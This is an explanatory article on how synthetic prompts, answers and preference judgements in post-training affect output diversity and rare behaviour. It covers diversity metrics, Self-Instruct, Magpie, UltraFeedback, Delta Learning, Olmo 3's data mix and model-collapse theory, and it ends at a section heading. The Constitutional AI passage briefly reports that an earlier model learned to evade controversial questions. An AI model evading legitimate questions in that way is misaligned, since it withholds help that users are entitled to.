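# Effects of synthetic data on diversity and rare behaviour in language model post-training

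## What post-training is and how diversity is measured

Post-training turns a language model from a general text predictor into an assistant by training it further on instructions, answers to them and judgements about which answers are better. People wrote most of this material for the early assistants, but other language models now write much of it. Model-generated prompts, answers and judgements are called synthetic data. Researchers have asked whether training on synthetic data narrows the range of a model's answers and removes behaviour that was already rare.

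Measuring a drop in diversity doesn't show what caused it or whether it is harmful. A model may give fewer kinds of answers after post-training because the synthetic data was narrow, or because any training towards a preferred kind of answer would have had the same effect. Some of the lost answers may have been mistakes.

### From base model to assistant

Development begins with pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Asked "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may name the city or continue with four more quiz questions, since both continuations occur in its training text. The model assigns each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens in order: p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and so on. Each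 reply is a random draw from this distribution. Post-training moves probability from some answers to others, and diversity is how widely the probability remains spread.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The answers often come from a stronger model, as *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) notes. The model that writes the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

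Preference optimisation trains a model towards answers that a judge ranked higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from people's rankings and then scores new answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. For each prompt, it raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a less preferred one, measured against a fixed reference model. Developers typically apply DPO after SFT, according to *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data.

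Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used model-written data at several stages of post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning version, Think, that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Its SFT set held about 2.3 million examples. Many of the prompts came from people, but two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. For DPO, the developers assembled 200,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote the preferred answer and a far smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. They treated the larger model's answer as the better one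 without ranking individual pairs. In RLVR, Think learned from groups of its own attempts at each problem, and the credit for an attempt was its reward minus the group's average. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets a credit of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Models wrote some of the tests for the programming problems, and a model judge scored open-ended chat between 0 and 1.

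*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the generation of synthetic data for Olmo 3 at about 4.9 million GPU-hours on one supercomputer. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's base-model training, so even the base model is not a clean baseline for measuring the effects of post-training.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by where the answers come from. Off-policy learning uses answers from outside the current model, and on-policy learning uses answers the model has just produced. Outside answers can introduce behaviour that the model would not reliably produce alone. Training on its own answers mostly improves behaviour it can already produce, though strong guidance can extend that range. In SFT, variety is therefore limited by the range of answers the student copies, while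 RLVR can reward only answers the model produces in its own attempts.

### Variety within a prompt, across prompts and between models

The tail of a distribution is the set of valid outputs that a model or population rarely produces, such as an unusual proof or a defensible opinion that few people hold. The modal answer is the most common reply to a prompt.

Variety among answers to one prompt differs from variety across prompts. Kirk and Mediratta, in a conference presentation, measured the two separately, comparing many outputs for one input for the first and outputs for many inputs for the second. A model that gives every user the same lentil soup recipe and the same bread recipe varies across prompts but never within one. Another model might vary its replies to each prompt but write about everything in the same style.

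Diversity between models is separate from diversity within a single model. If ten assistants each give a wide range of answers, but the range is the same for all of them, a person gains little by consulting several. Ten models that each repeat one answer may still give ten different answers in total.

### Diversity loss and model collapse

Diversity loss is a measured fall in the variety of a model's outputs, whatever the cause. It can happen in one round of training and without any synthetic text, since human rankings can also push a model towards a single style. Model collapse happens over successive generations, as each model is trained on the previous model's outputs and the models degrade. The degradation often starts in the tail of the distribution, because each finite sample can easily miss rare items.

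Researchers disagree about which kind of degradation counts as model collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 earlier papers by hand and found eight definitions, though many of the papers gave none explicitly. Three are based on average error on real data, and count any rise, only a catastrophic rise, or only a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole clusters vanish or blur together, its tail disappears, or models begin to produce things that the real data would never contain. Under the last, collapse is a change in how fast a model improves with more data.

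Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result, depending on their criterion for collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues recount a dispute over an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen, while a second team concluded from the same graph that the models had avoided collapse, because error had stopped rising.

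*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by the model's parameters: as the number of generations grows without limit, they are almost certain to lie at least some fixed distance from the true ones, even with very large samples. This definition does not refer to rare outputs. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still had no general definition at the end of 2025. Readers therefore cannot infer much about rare outputs from a finding of collapse, or of no collapse, without knowing what the study measured.

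### Measures of diversity

Suppose someone asks a model sixteen times what a town should do with its empty library. Eight answers propose flats and eight propose a youth club, but all are worded differently, such as "Convert it into homes" and "Housing would be the best use of the building". The set has high lexical diversity because the words differ, but low semantic diversity because it expresses only two ideas.

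N-gram diversity, in its simplest form, is the number of different runs of n consecutive words divided by the total number of such runs. If no run of three words occurs twice in the library answers, they score 1, the maximum. Long outputs repeat runs more often by chance, so *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) divides instead by the number of different runs that random draws of the same length would contain. Self-BLEU compares each output with the others in the set using BLEU, a score of word overlap from machine translation, so a high value means low diversity. Both measures count a paraphrase as a new answer.

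To compare outputs by meaning, researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. To compute the Vendi score, researchers arrange the same similarities for K outputs in a K × K matrix, divide the matrix by K, find its eigenvalues λ and compute exp(−Σ λ log λ). The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and K when they are wholly unrelated, so *The Vendi Score* (2022) interprets it as the effective number of distinct items.

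If answers that share an idea had similarity 1 and all others had similarity 0, sixteen answers would score as follows.

| Ideas among the sixteen answers | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fifteen answers with one idea, one with another | 0.13 | 1.26 |
| Two ideas, eight answers each | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| Four ideas, four answers each | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Sixteen ideas | 1.00 | 16.00 |

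As the number of ideas grows, embedding distance levels off, while the Vendi score rises in proportion. Going from four ideas to sixteen adds only 0.2 to the distance. Real embeddings also put answers to the same question fairly close together, since the answers share a topic. If the flats and the youth club had a similarity of 0.6, the library answers would have an embedding distance of about 0.21 and a Vendi score of about 1.65.

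Both measures miss any differences between outputs that the embedding model doesn't capture. Ospanov and Farnia (2025) point out in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* that the computation needed to find the eigenvalues for the Vendi score limits how many samples one can use, which is a problem when looking for rare outputs.

N-gram diversity can rise while embedding diversity falls. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that n-gram diversity rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An n-gram measure alone would have shown only a large gain in variety. They also used a classifier that judges whether one output implies or contradicts another, because two conflicting opinions can have similar embeddings. A high score on that test may reflect a real range of views or a model that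 contradicts itself.

Entropy, −Σ p log p, is highest when probability is spread evenly over many outcomes, and its value depends on what counts as an outcome. The library answers have an entropy of 4 bits if the outcomes are the sixteen wordings, and 1 bit if they are the two ideas. Entropy over the next token takes less compute to calculate, but it often reflects only uncertainty about phrasing. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

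Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If a model's perplexity on human writing rises, the model may have lost coverage of some of that writing. Low perplexity on generated text means only that the text is predictable to the scoring model. Because perplexity is based on an average, it can be low even when the model predicts a few passages badly.

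Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose two models are each right half the time on a single attempt. If the first has an independent 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every problem, its pass@16 is above 99.9 per cent. If the second always repeats the same answer to a given problem, its pass@16 is still 50 per cent. Pass@k works only when answers can be checked, and it mixes skill with variety, because sixteen successes by the same route count as much as sixteen by different routes. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore also counts the different answers among the attempts.

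### Measuring the tail

Most of these measures weight an output by how often it occurs, so they can miss the loss of a rare one. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, raise this problem for the Vendi score and offer variants that can give rare items more weight. Suppose a model gives a certain answer once in a hundred times, and that answer is at distance 1 from the common answers, which are 0.3 apart on average. If training removes the rare answer, the expected embedding distance between two sampled outputs falls from 0.314 to 0.300, and slightly more variety among the common answers would cancel the change.

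A small sample will probably miss that answer. Sixteen draws have about a 15 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 300 draws. Sampling settings can also exclude rare answers. Karouzos and colleagues drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together hold 95 per cent of the probability. This is common practice and fair to all the models they compared, but it cuts off part of the tail before anyone measures it.

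Average accuracy has the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on improbable cases. If rare cases make up 1 per cent of a test and the error on them rises from 20 to 100 per cent, the overall error rises by only 0.8 percentage points. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes the early phase of model collapse as one in which rare patterns thin out while average performance appears stable.

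A diversity score also does not show which outputs went missing, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge about the perspectives in their own data. Identifying them requires a list of the categories that should appear. Coverage of rare categories is the share of categories on such a list that appear at least once, with each counted equally. Its accuracy depends on the quality of the list and the sample.

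Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, use a reference dataset in place of a list. They calculate the least movement needed to turn a candidate dataset's topic distribution into the reference's, then subtract the movement needed to take each candidate topic to its nearest reference topic. The remainder is large when the candidate dataset has little or nothing on whole topics, even if everything in it is on subject. Topics still count in proportion to their size, so a topic that makes up 1 per cent of the reference has little effect on the score.

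One way to measure variety between models is to compute the share of a model's answers that no other model gives. The result depends on which models are compared and on the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. The answers also need to be checked for validity, because nonsensical answers are often unique and would raise the share.

Measuring accuracy on rare cases requires a test set made up of them. This test measures whether a model can handle a rare case when a question calls for it, but not whether the model ever produces that case without being asked about it. For example, a model may answer every question about an obscure river correctly but never mention it when asked to name a river.

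## How synthetic instructions and preference data are made

Models can produce prompts, answers and preference judgements cheaply. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference judgement costs about $1.30 and a synthetic one costs between one and two cents, including the conversation it refers to.

When a model generates prompts, it writes common kinds more often than rare ones. Filtering out bad examples also removes some good ones.

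### Writing the prompts

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) described a method that many later pipelines build on. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 example tasks to start a growing pool of instructions. In each round, they showed the base GPT-3 model eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, writing the input first produced too many examples with the same label. When asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for example, the model mostly wrote correct ones. The researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

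A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the combined length of the texts. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" share six of their seven words and score 0.86, so the filter would reject whichever came second, even though their subjects differ. "Compose some verses on the sea" scores 0.31 against the first and would pass, although it asks for the same thing.

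The process produced 52,445 instructions. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that 92 per cent described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. In discussing the method's limitations, Wang and colleagues said they expected most of the benefit to go to tasks that are common in pretraining text and warned that the method might be brittle on uncommon and creative instructions, but they did not measure this.

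Evol-Instruct, the method in *WizardLM* (2023), makes existing prompts harder. It started with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset that another model had generated from 175 human-written seeds using the Self-Instruct method. ChatGPT rewrote the prompts over four rounds, each time following one of six instructions picked at random. Five make a prompt more demanding by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or complicating the input. The sixth is to write a new prompt in the same domain that is "even more rare". If all six are equally likely in each round, a prompt has a (5/6)⁴, or 48 per cent, chance of going through all four rounds without the sixth being picked. About half of the final prompts are therefore elaborations of an Alpaca prompt, and the rest are supposed to stay within its domain.

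ChatGPT also answered the rewritten prompts. The pipeline dropped a prompt if its answer contained the word "sorry" and ran to fewer than 80 words, on the assumption that the model had struggled. This rule also removes prompts that deserved a refusal. It could remove a rare prompt that the sixth instruction had just created, because the model had seen little like it.

Human experts had to design the rewriting rules for each domain, since a rule such as asking for a faster algorithm makes sense for code but not for chat. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model for this step too, so people no longer decide what counts as a harder prompt. The model lists ways to make a prompt more complex, plans a rewrite, carries it out and reviews the result.

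*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generated instructions without seed prompts. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. *Magpie* gave Llama 3 Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, Llama 3 wrote something a user might ask. *Magpie* then sent that prompt back to the model for an answer. Repeating this with two sizes of Llama 3 produced 4 million instructions.

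The model generates each kind of prompt in proportion to the probability it assigns to it. If a kind of request has a probability of one in a million, 3 million samples will contain about three on average, with a 5 per cent chance of none. More than half of the prompts from the larger Llama were requests for information, which Xu and colleagues consider similar to real users' requests. On a two-dimensional map of embeddings, the prompts covered the whole area occupied by Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and a third synthetic dataset. This is evidence of broad coverage, but such a map does not reliably show how many examples lie in the sparse regions.

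### Writing and checking the answers

The simplest way to get answers is to send each prompt to a teacher model once and keep the reply. For reasoning models, the reply includes a reasoning trace, the working the model writes out before its final answer. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger teacher rewrite the answers in their Self-Instruct data, the student's results improved by 10 per cent. But answers from a single teacher all share its habits of phrasing and its usual ways of solving a problem.

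When a program can check answers, developers often use rejection sampling. The teacher model attempts each problem N times, and only attempts that pass the check go into the dataset. A problem with success rate s therefore contributes N × s examples on average. With sixteen attempts, a problem that the teacher solves 90 per cent of the time contributes about fourteen examples on average. A problem that it solves 5 per cent of the time contributes fewer than one on average, and has a 44 per cent chance of contributing none. Unless developers cap the number of examples per problem, the dataset over-represents problems the teacher already solves reliably.

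Within a single problem, a fair check preserves the balance between correct methods. If the teacher uses one valid proof nine times as often as another, the accepted answers will have roughly the same ratio. An unusual method can still go missing if it never came up in sixteen attempts or if the check was too narrow to accept it.

Pipelines can also start from the answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human-written web documents as answers and had a model write an instruction for each, so the answers have the variety of human writing. However, the same model also selects which pairs are good enough to train on, and it may filter out unusual documents.

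### Building preference pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used preference dataset built on 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. Four models, picked at random from a pool of seventeen for each prompt, each wrote an answer. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Researchers can turn the scores into preference pairs by treating a higher-scoring answer as preferred.

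UltraFeedback uses models of different sizes from the same series so that a single writing style appears in both good and bad answers. Ten of the seventeen models came from the LLaMA family, and several of those had been trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so the pool was less varied than its size suggests. The scores also reflect GPT-4's preferences. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human choices in about 67 per cent of comparisons, averaged over four human preference datasets.

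A single judgement from a model is noisy and can depend on which answer comes first. Banerjee and colleagues therefore had a judge compare each pair 32 times in random order and kept the majority verdict. On average, 92 per cent of the votes on a helpfulness pair went to the winner, and 88 per cent on a summarisation pair. A majority verdict reduces noise but doesn't record how divided the votes were, so a pair that splits 17 to 15 enters the data in the same form as one that splits 32 to 0. People may not agree on a clear winner for some pairs either. When two members of the team each judged the same 50 pairs of summaries to validate a different judge, they agreed on only 60 per cent.

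Developers can also give the judge written principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements about harm with a list of about ten principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. The model criticised and rewrote each reply several times, using a randomly drawn principle each time, and the final versions became SFT data. The resulting model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the one that better fitted a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgements about helpfulness.

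The result depends heavily on a few sentences, which the authors say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes. Human judgements had also introduced a bias in earlier work, where crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests and the model learned to evade controversial questions too. The new method favoured replies that engage with the request and explain the objection.

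Delta Learning, the method used to make Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs, needs no judge because it treats the stronger model's answer as the better one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used answers from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to train a model with 8 billion. The 8-billion model matched Tülu 3, an open model trained on answers from far larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, on a set of eleven benchmarks. The student learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, so the individual answers can be worse than what it already produces.

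In a small experiment in the same paper, Geng and colleagues trained a Llama model on answers with only two or three bold section headings. Before training, the model used an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring three headings to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring two headings to three | 1.1 |
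| DPO, with three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it far past them, until it was turning nearly every word into a heading. The reason lies in what DPO minimises. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p the model in training and p₀ the reference model, the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))]),

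where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss keeps falling as the gap inside the brackets widens. Nothing in it tells the model to stop at the number of headings in the preferred answer. Any consistent difference between a large model's answers and a small one's, including a difference in style that nobody intended to teach, can therefore grow well beyond its size in the data.

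### Curation

Curation selects from the raw output. Deduplication by wording has the weakness described above for Self-Instruct, so Xu and colleagues measured each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour in embedding space and removed repeats. Deduplication by meaning can increase the share of rare examples. Ettinger and colleagues prepared mathematics problems for a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning alone. They clustered three large collections by meaning and kept one problem per cluster, so 500 near-copies counted no more than one problem with no copies. But clustering can group problems that have similar wording and an important difference, and then only one of them is kept.

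Quality scores usually come from a model as well. Xu and colleagues had the smaller Llama 3 model rate every Magpie prompt from "very poor" to "excellent", including those it had generated. A developer who keeps only the highest-rated prompts may exclude strange but valid ones that the model rated lower.

Tags let developers see what a dataset covers. InsTag (2023) uses ChatGPT to attach free-form topic and intention tags to every prompt. It measures a dataset's diversity by the number of different tags and its complexity by the average number of tags per prompt. Selecting prompts that add new tags favours breadth, but InsTag first drops tags that occur only a few times, so the rarest topics don't count. Infinity Instruct, a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, selected about 7.4 million instructions from a pool of more than 100 million, then evolved a smaller set of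 chat instructions from selected examples. The first step discarded more than nine in ten candidates, so the selection rules strongly affected what remained.

### The composition of Olmo 3's data

Readers can trace these choices in the Olmo 3 model family because its developers published the data for every stage. The family includes Think, the reasoning version, and Instruct, which answers directly. The shares below are calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' counts, and the SFT figures for Think are for the smaller Think model.

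| Share of examples (%) | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Think DPO | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 20 | 21 | 33 | 28 |
| Mathematics and science | 42 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Code | 30 | 15 | 12 | 16 |
| Safety | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Multilingual | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Puzzles, tool use and other | 0 | 37 | 27 | 19 |
| Total examples | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 | 200,000 | 259,922 |

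Think's SFT set contains far fewer distinct prompts than examples. A third of the examples, 753,000, come from one collection of about 47,000 mathematics problems, each repeated sixteen times with different reasoning. The student trains on several solutions to each problem, but all of them came from one teacher, QwQ-32B.

The two main teacher models also generated answers for largely different kinds of prompts. QwQ-32B generated most of the answers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. DeepSeek R1 generated most of those for chat, safety and multilingual prompts. The student model was therefore seldom trained on answers from both teachers for the same kind of task. For one large set of programming problems, QwQ-32B generated up to sixteen answers per problem, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

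Ettinger and colleagues then removed incomplete or very repetitive reasoning, mentions of other developers, and traces with many Chinese characters or with what they describe as Chinese political values. They also sorted prompts by topic and cut back on those unsuited to the model, such as requests for images and excess simple greetings. Some of these filters fix errors and others deliberately remove a language or a viewpoint, but both kinds would lower a diversity score.

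Instruct's SFT data came from a wider range of sources. Real users' prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, make up 14 per cent of it, against 4 per cent for Think. Logic puzzles and similar checkable reasoning tasks make up 22 per cent. Another 11 per cent consists of tool-use examples, and for most of these GPT models invented the entire exchange: the user's request, the assistant's actions and the tool's replies. The developers also replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older datasets with answers by GPT-4.1. This probably raised the quality, but it also meant that a single model wrote more of the data.

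Prompts from real people are uneven too. Ettinger and colleagues found that four role-play characters, Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, each appeared between 957 and 1,284 times in a set of 57,819 chat prompts for reinforcement learning. They limited every character to ten appearances. They also limited WildChat to 35 per cent of the preference prompts, and suggest in a footnote that they did so because of what they saw when reading its prompts.

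The developers filtered reinforcement learning chat prompts that had reference answers by having a smaller model answer each one eight times. They dropped prompts on which its answers overlapped very little or very much with the reference, to remove noisy, overly hard and overly easy prompts. Low overlap can also mean that a prompt has many good answers besides the reference. For the smaller Think model, they also removed prompts that the model itself got right in at least six of eight attempts.

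Think's preference data consists entirely of Delta Learning pairs. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

For Instruct, the developers combined such pairs with others ranked by a GPT judge, and added 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Their first set of judged pairs brought no gain over older data, apparently because nearly all the candidate answers were good and differed too little for the judge to rank them usefully. Results improved when the developers included answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. This method discards the candidates between the best and the worst, including any that were good in an unusual way.

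Both kinds of pair favoured long answers. In a fifth of the Delta Learning pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the other. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. A consistent difference in tone or opinion between Qwen 3 32B and the smaller Qwen 3 model would be much harder to notice than a difference in length, and DPO could amplify it in the same way.

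Ettinger and colleagues chose the SFT mix by training trial models on 100,000 examples plus up to 100,000 from one further category, then comparing benchmark scores. Adding instructions with precise constraints raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0. Every category helped on at least one benchmark, so they included some of each. This method would show no benefit from data that only widened the range of valid answers. For DPO, nine mixes that the developers put together by judgement beat random sampling. Informal conversations with the candidate models also helped them decide which one to release.

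### What other developers disclosed in 2026

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the reward model for RLHF was Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM, whose name suggests it was built from a Qwen 3 model. NVIDIA also released SFT datasets and reinforcement learning tasks for Nemotron 3 Super. Its successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), went through SFT and then learned from several specialised teacher models, which guided it on answers it had written itself.

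*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training one such teacher, for chat. The earlier model's training compared its answers with each other. Now a model judge compares each answer with one fixed answer to the same prompt from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and averages its scores over a list of criteria. An unusual answer therefore has to score well against that single reply. The developers also added "newly collected preference data", which could mean judgements by people or by models.

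Synthetic data also passes from one developer to the next. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that another developer trained its model on an entirely synthetic NVIDIA instruction dataset. People contributed to it indirectly, through the mathematics and science questions used as seeds and the university-level texts behind some of the questions. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models generated the examples, and anyone who distributes a model trained on them must comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

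QwQ-32B is also a Qwen model, so Qwen and DeepSeek models supplied training text for both Olmo 3 and EngGPT2, which have different developers. Models from separate organisations may therefore become more alike even if each organisation's dataset is varied.

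## What theory predicts about rare outputs

A rare output can be missing from synthetic data by chance if the sample is too small. Sampling settings can also suppress it, as can a judge that prefers more common answers. Each effect has a short formula, and most theorems about model collapse describe what happens when the effects repeat over successive rounds of training.

### Small samples

Suppose a teacher model shows a behaviour with probability p, and a developer collects n independent answers from it. The chance that none of them contains the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent and n is 200, that chance is about 13 per cent.

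The risk of missing any one behaviour is modest, but it adds up over many. If the teacher has a hundred equally likely ways of answering, a set of 200 samples will miss about thirteen of them on average. The rest will then average slightly more than 1 per cent of the set each. Across many such sets, every behaviour still averages 1 per cent, so chance alone doesn't favour any of them.

The n in this formula is the number of examples in which the behaviour could have appeared, which can be far smaller than the dataset. A set of two million examples may include only 200 questions about contract law. A behaviour missing from the data may survive in the student if the student learned it in pretraining. But SFT raises the probability of the answers in the data, which usually lowers the probability of other answers.

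### Temperature and nucleus sampling

Developers often sample from a teacher with settings that make likely tokens even more likely, such as a temperature τ below 1. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a teacher model answers a question with one of two tokens, which it gives 90 and 10 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the ratio between them from 9:1 to 9^(1/0.7), or about 23:1, which leaves the rarer answer at 4.2 per cent. If a student copies this distribution perfectly and is also sampled at 0.7, the ratio reaches about 89:1 and the rarer answer falls to 1.1 per cent. A larger sample would not prevent this loss, because it doesn't come from chance. The change is an improvement if the rarer answer is a mistake.

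Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the common answer reaches the threshold alone, so the rarer one is discarded at once. With the original probabilities, a threshold of 0.95 would keep both answers. But a temperature of 0.7 raises the common answer's probability to 95.8 per cent, so the rarer answer is discarded at this threshold too.

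A long answer involves many token choices, so it can be rare even when none of its tokens is very unlikely, and truncated sampling may not remove it. If an answer takes the less likely side of a 60/40 choice ten times, its probability is about one in ten thousand. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both options at every step, so the answer remains possible. The same sampling would exclude an unusual proof that begins with a very unlikely token.

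### Training over several generations

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They traced it to two main sources of error, as Seddik, Chen and colleagues summarise in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024). Statistical error arises because a finite sample cannot capture all the information in the original distribution. Functional error arises because a real model may be unable to represent that distribution, however much data it has. In Shumailov and colleagues' account, the early loss of rare outputs leads to the later loss of nearly all variety.

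One mathematical analysis used a single bell curve. It fits a mean and variance to n samples, draws n new samples from the fitted curve, and repeats. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. Even if that factor averages exactly one, repeated multiplication drives the variance towards zero, just as a 50 per cent gain followed by a 50 per cent loss leaves 75 per cent of the starting amount. The tails disappear first because they lie furthest from the centre of the shrinking curve.

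Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how fast collapse happens. For the bell curve, the spread falls to roughly zero after about n rounds, where n is the sample size in each round. For words, the time until the model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred five times would therefore disappear about twenty times sooner than one that occurred a hundred times. Ott proved that, for the bell curve and for linear regression, collapse is almost certain in every run, not just on average, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use.

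A single bell curve has little in common with language, so Seddik and colleagues analysed a simple next-token predictor. For each context, the model records how often each token followed it in the training data and uses those frequencies as its probabilities. Each generation trains on n tokens per context from the previous one. Let S be the chance that two tokens drawn from the model for the same context are identical. After m generations, its expected value satisfies

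1 − Sₘ = (1 − 1/n)ᵐ (1 − S₀).

The chance of drawing two different tokens shrinks by a fraction 1/n in each generation, where n is the number of samples per generation. For a 90/10 split, the chance starts at 18 per cent and, with 200 samples per generation, is still 10.9 per cent after a hundred generations. A single round at a temperature of 0.7, an ordinary setting, lowers it from 18 to 8 per cent, which is a larger drop than a hundred generations of random sampling produce.

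Rarer tokens are more likely to be lost, because a token that does not appear in one generation's samples has a probability of zero in every later generation. With 200 samples per generation, a token that starts at 1 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of being lost after the first generation, 28 per cent after the second and a little over 50 per cent after the fifth.

Seddik and colleagues proved that the process always ends with one token holding all the probability. Each token's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so the rarer answer in a 90/10 split ends up with all the probability in a tenth of runs. For that split with 200 samples, their bounds put the expected time to total collapse between 73 and 7,165 generations. Their simulations suggest that this time grows in proportion to the number of samples, which would place it nearer the lower end.

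This model treats every context separately, so if a token disappears after one phrase, training on similar phrases cannot bring it back. Neural networks share what they learn between contexts, which can protect a rare output or spread its loss to other contexts. The theorem also assumes that each generation trains only on the output of the previous one. Seddik and colleagues call this a worst case that is unlikely to occur in practice.

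They then studied training in which each generation learns from the same N real examples plus n synthetic ones from the latest model. The expected distance from the first model stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of generations. To guarantee that this distance stays very small, n can grow only with the logarithm of N, and they conclude that the synthetic data "should be exponentially smaller" than the real data.

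That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since it comes from an upper limit on the distance and the true distance could be far smaller. Another formula in the same paper suggests a milder effect. If S is 0.10 in the real distribution and N is 100, S rises only to about 0.11 even when synthetic examples vastly outnumber real ones. But S depends mostly on common tokens, and the real examples can preserve only the tokens they contain. A token with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from 100 real examples.

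Collapse also depends on which earlier data each generation trains on. In simulations with ten samples per generation, training on outputs from only the last few models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When each generation instead drew its data at random from the original data and the outputs of all earlier models, only one run in a hundred collapsed within 500 generations.

### Cutting a heavy tail

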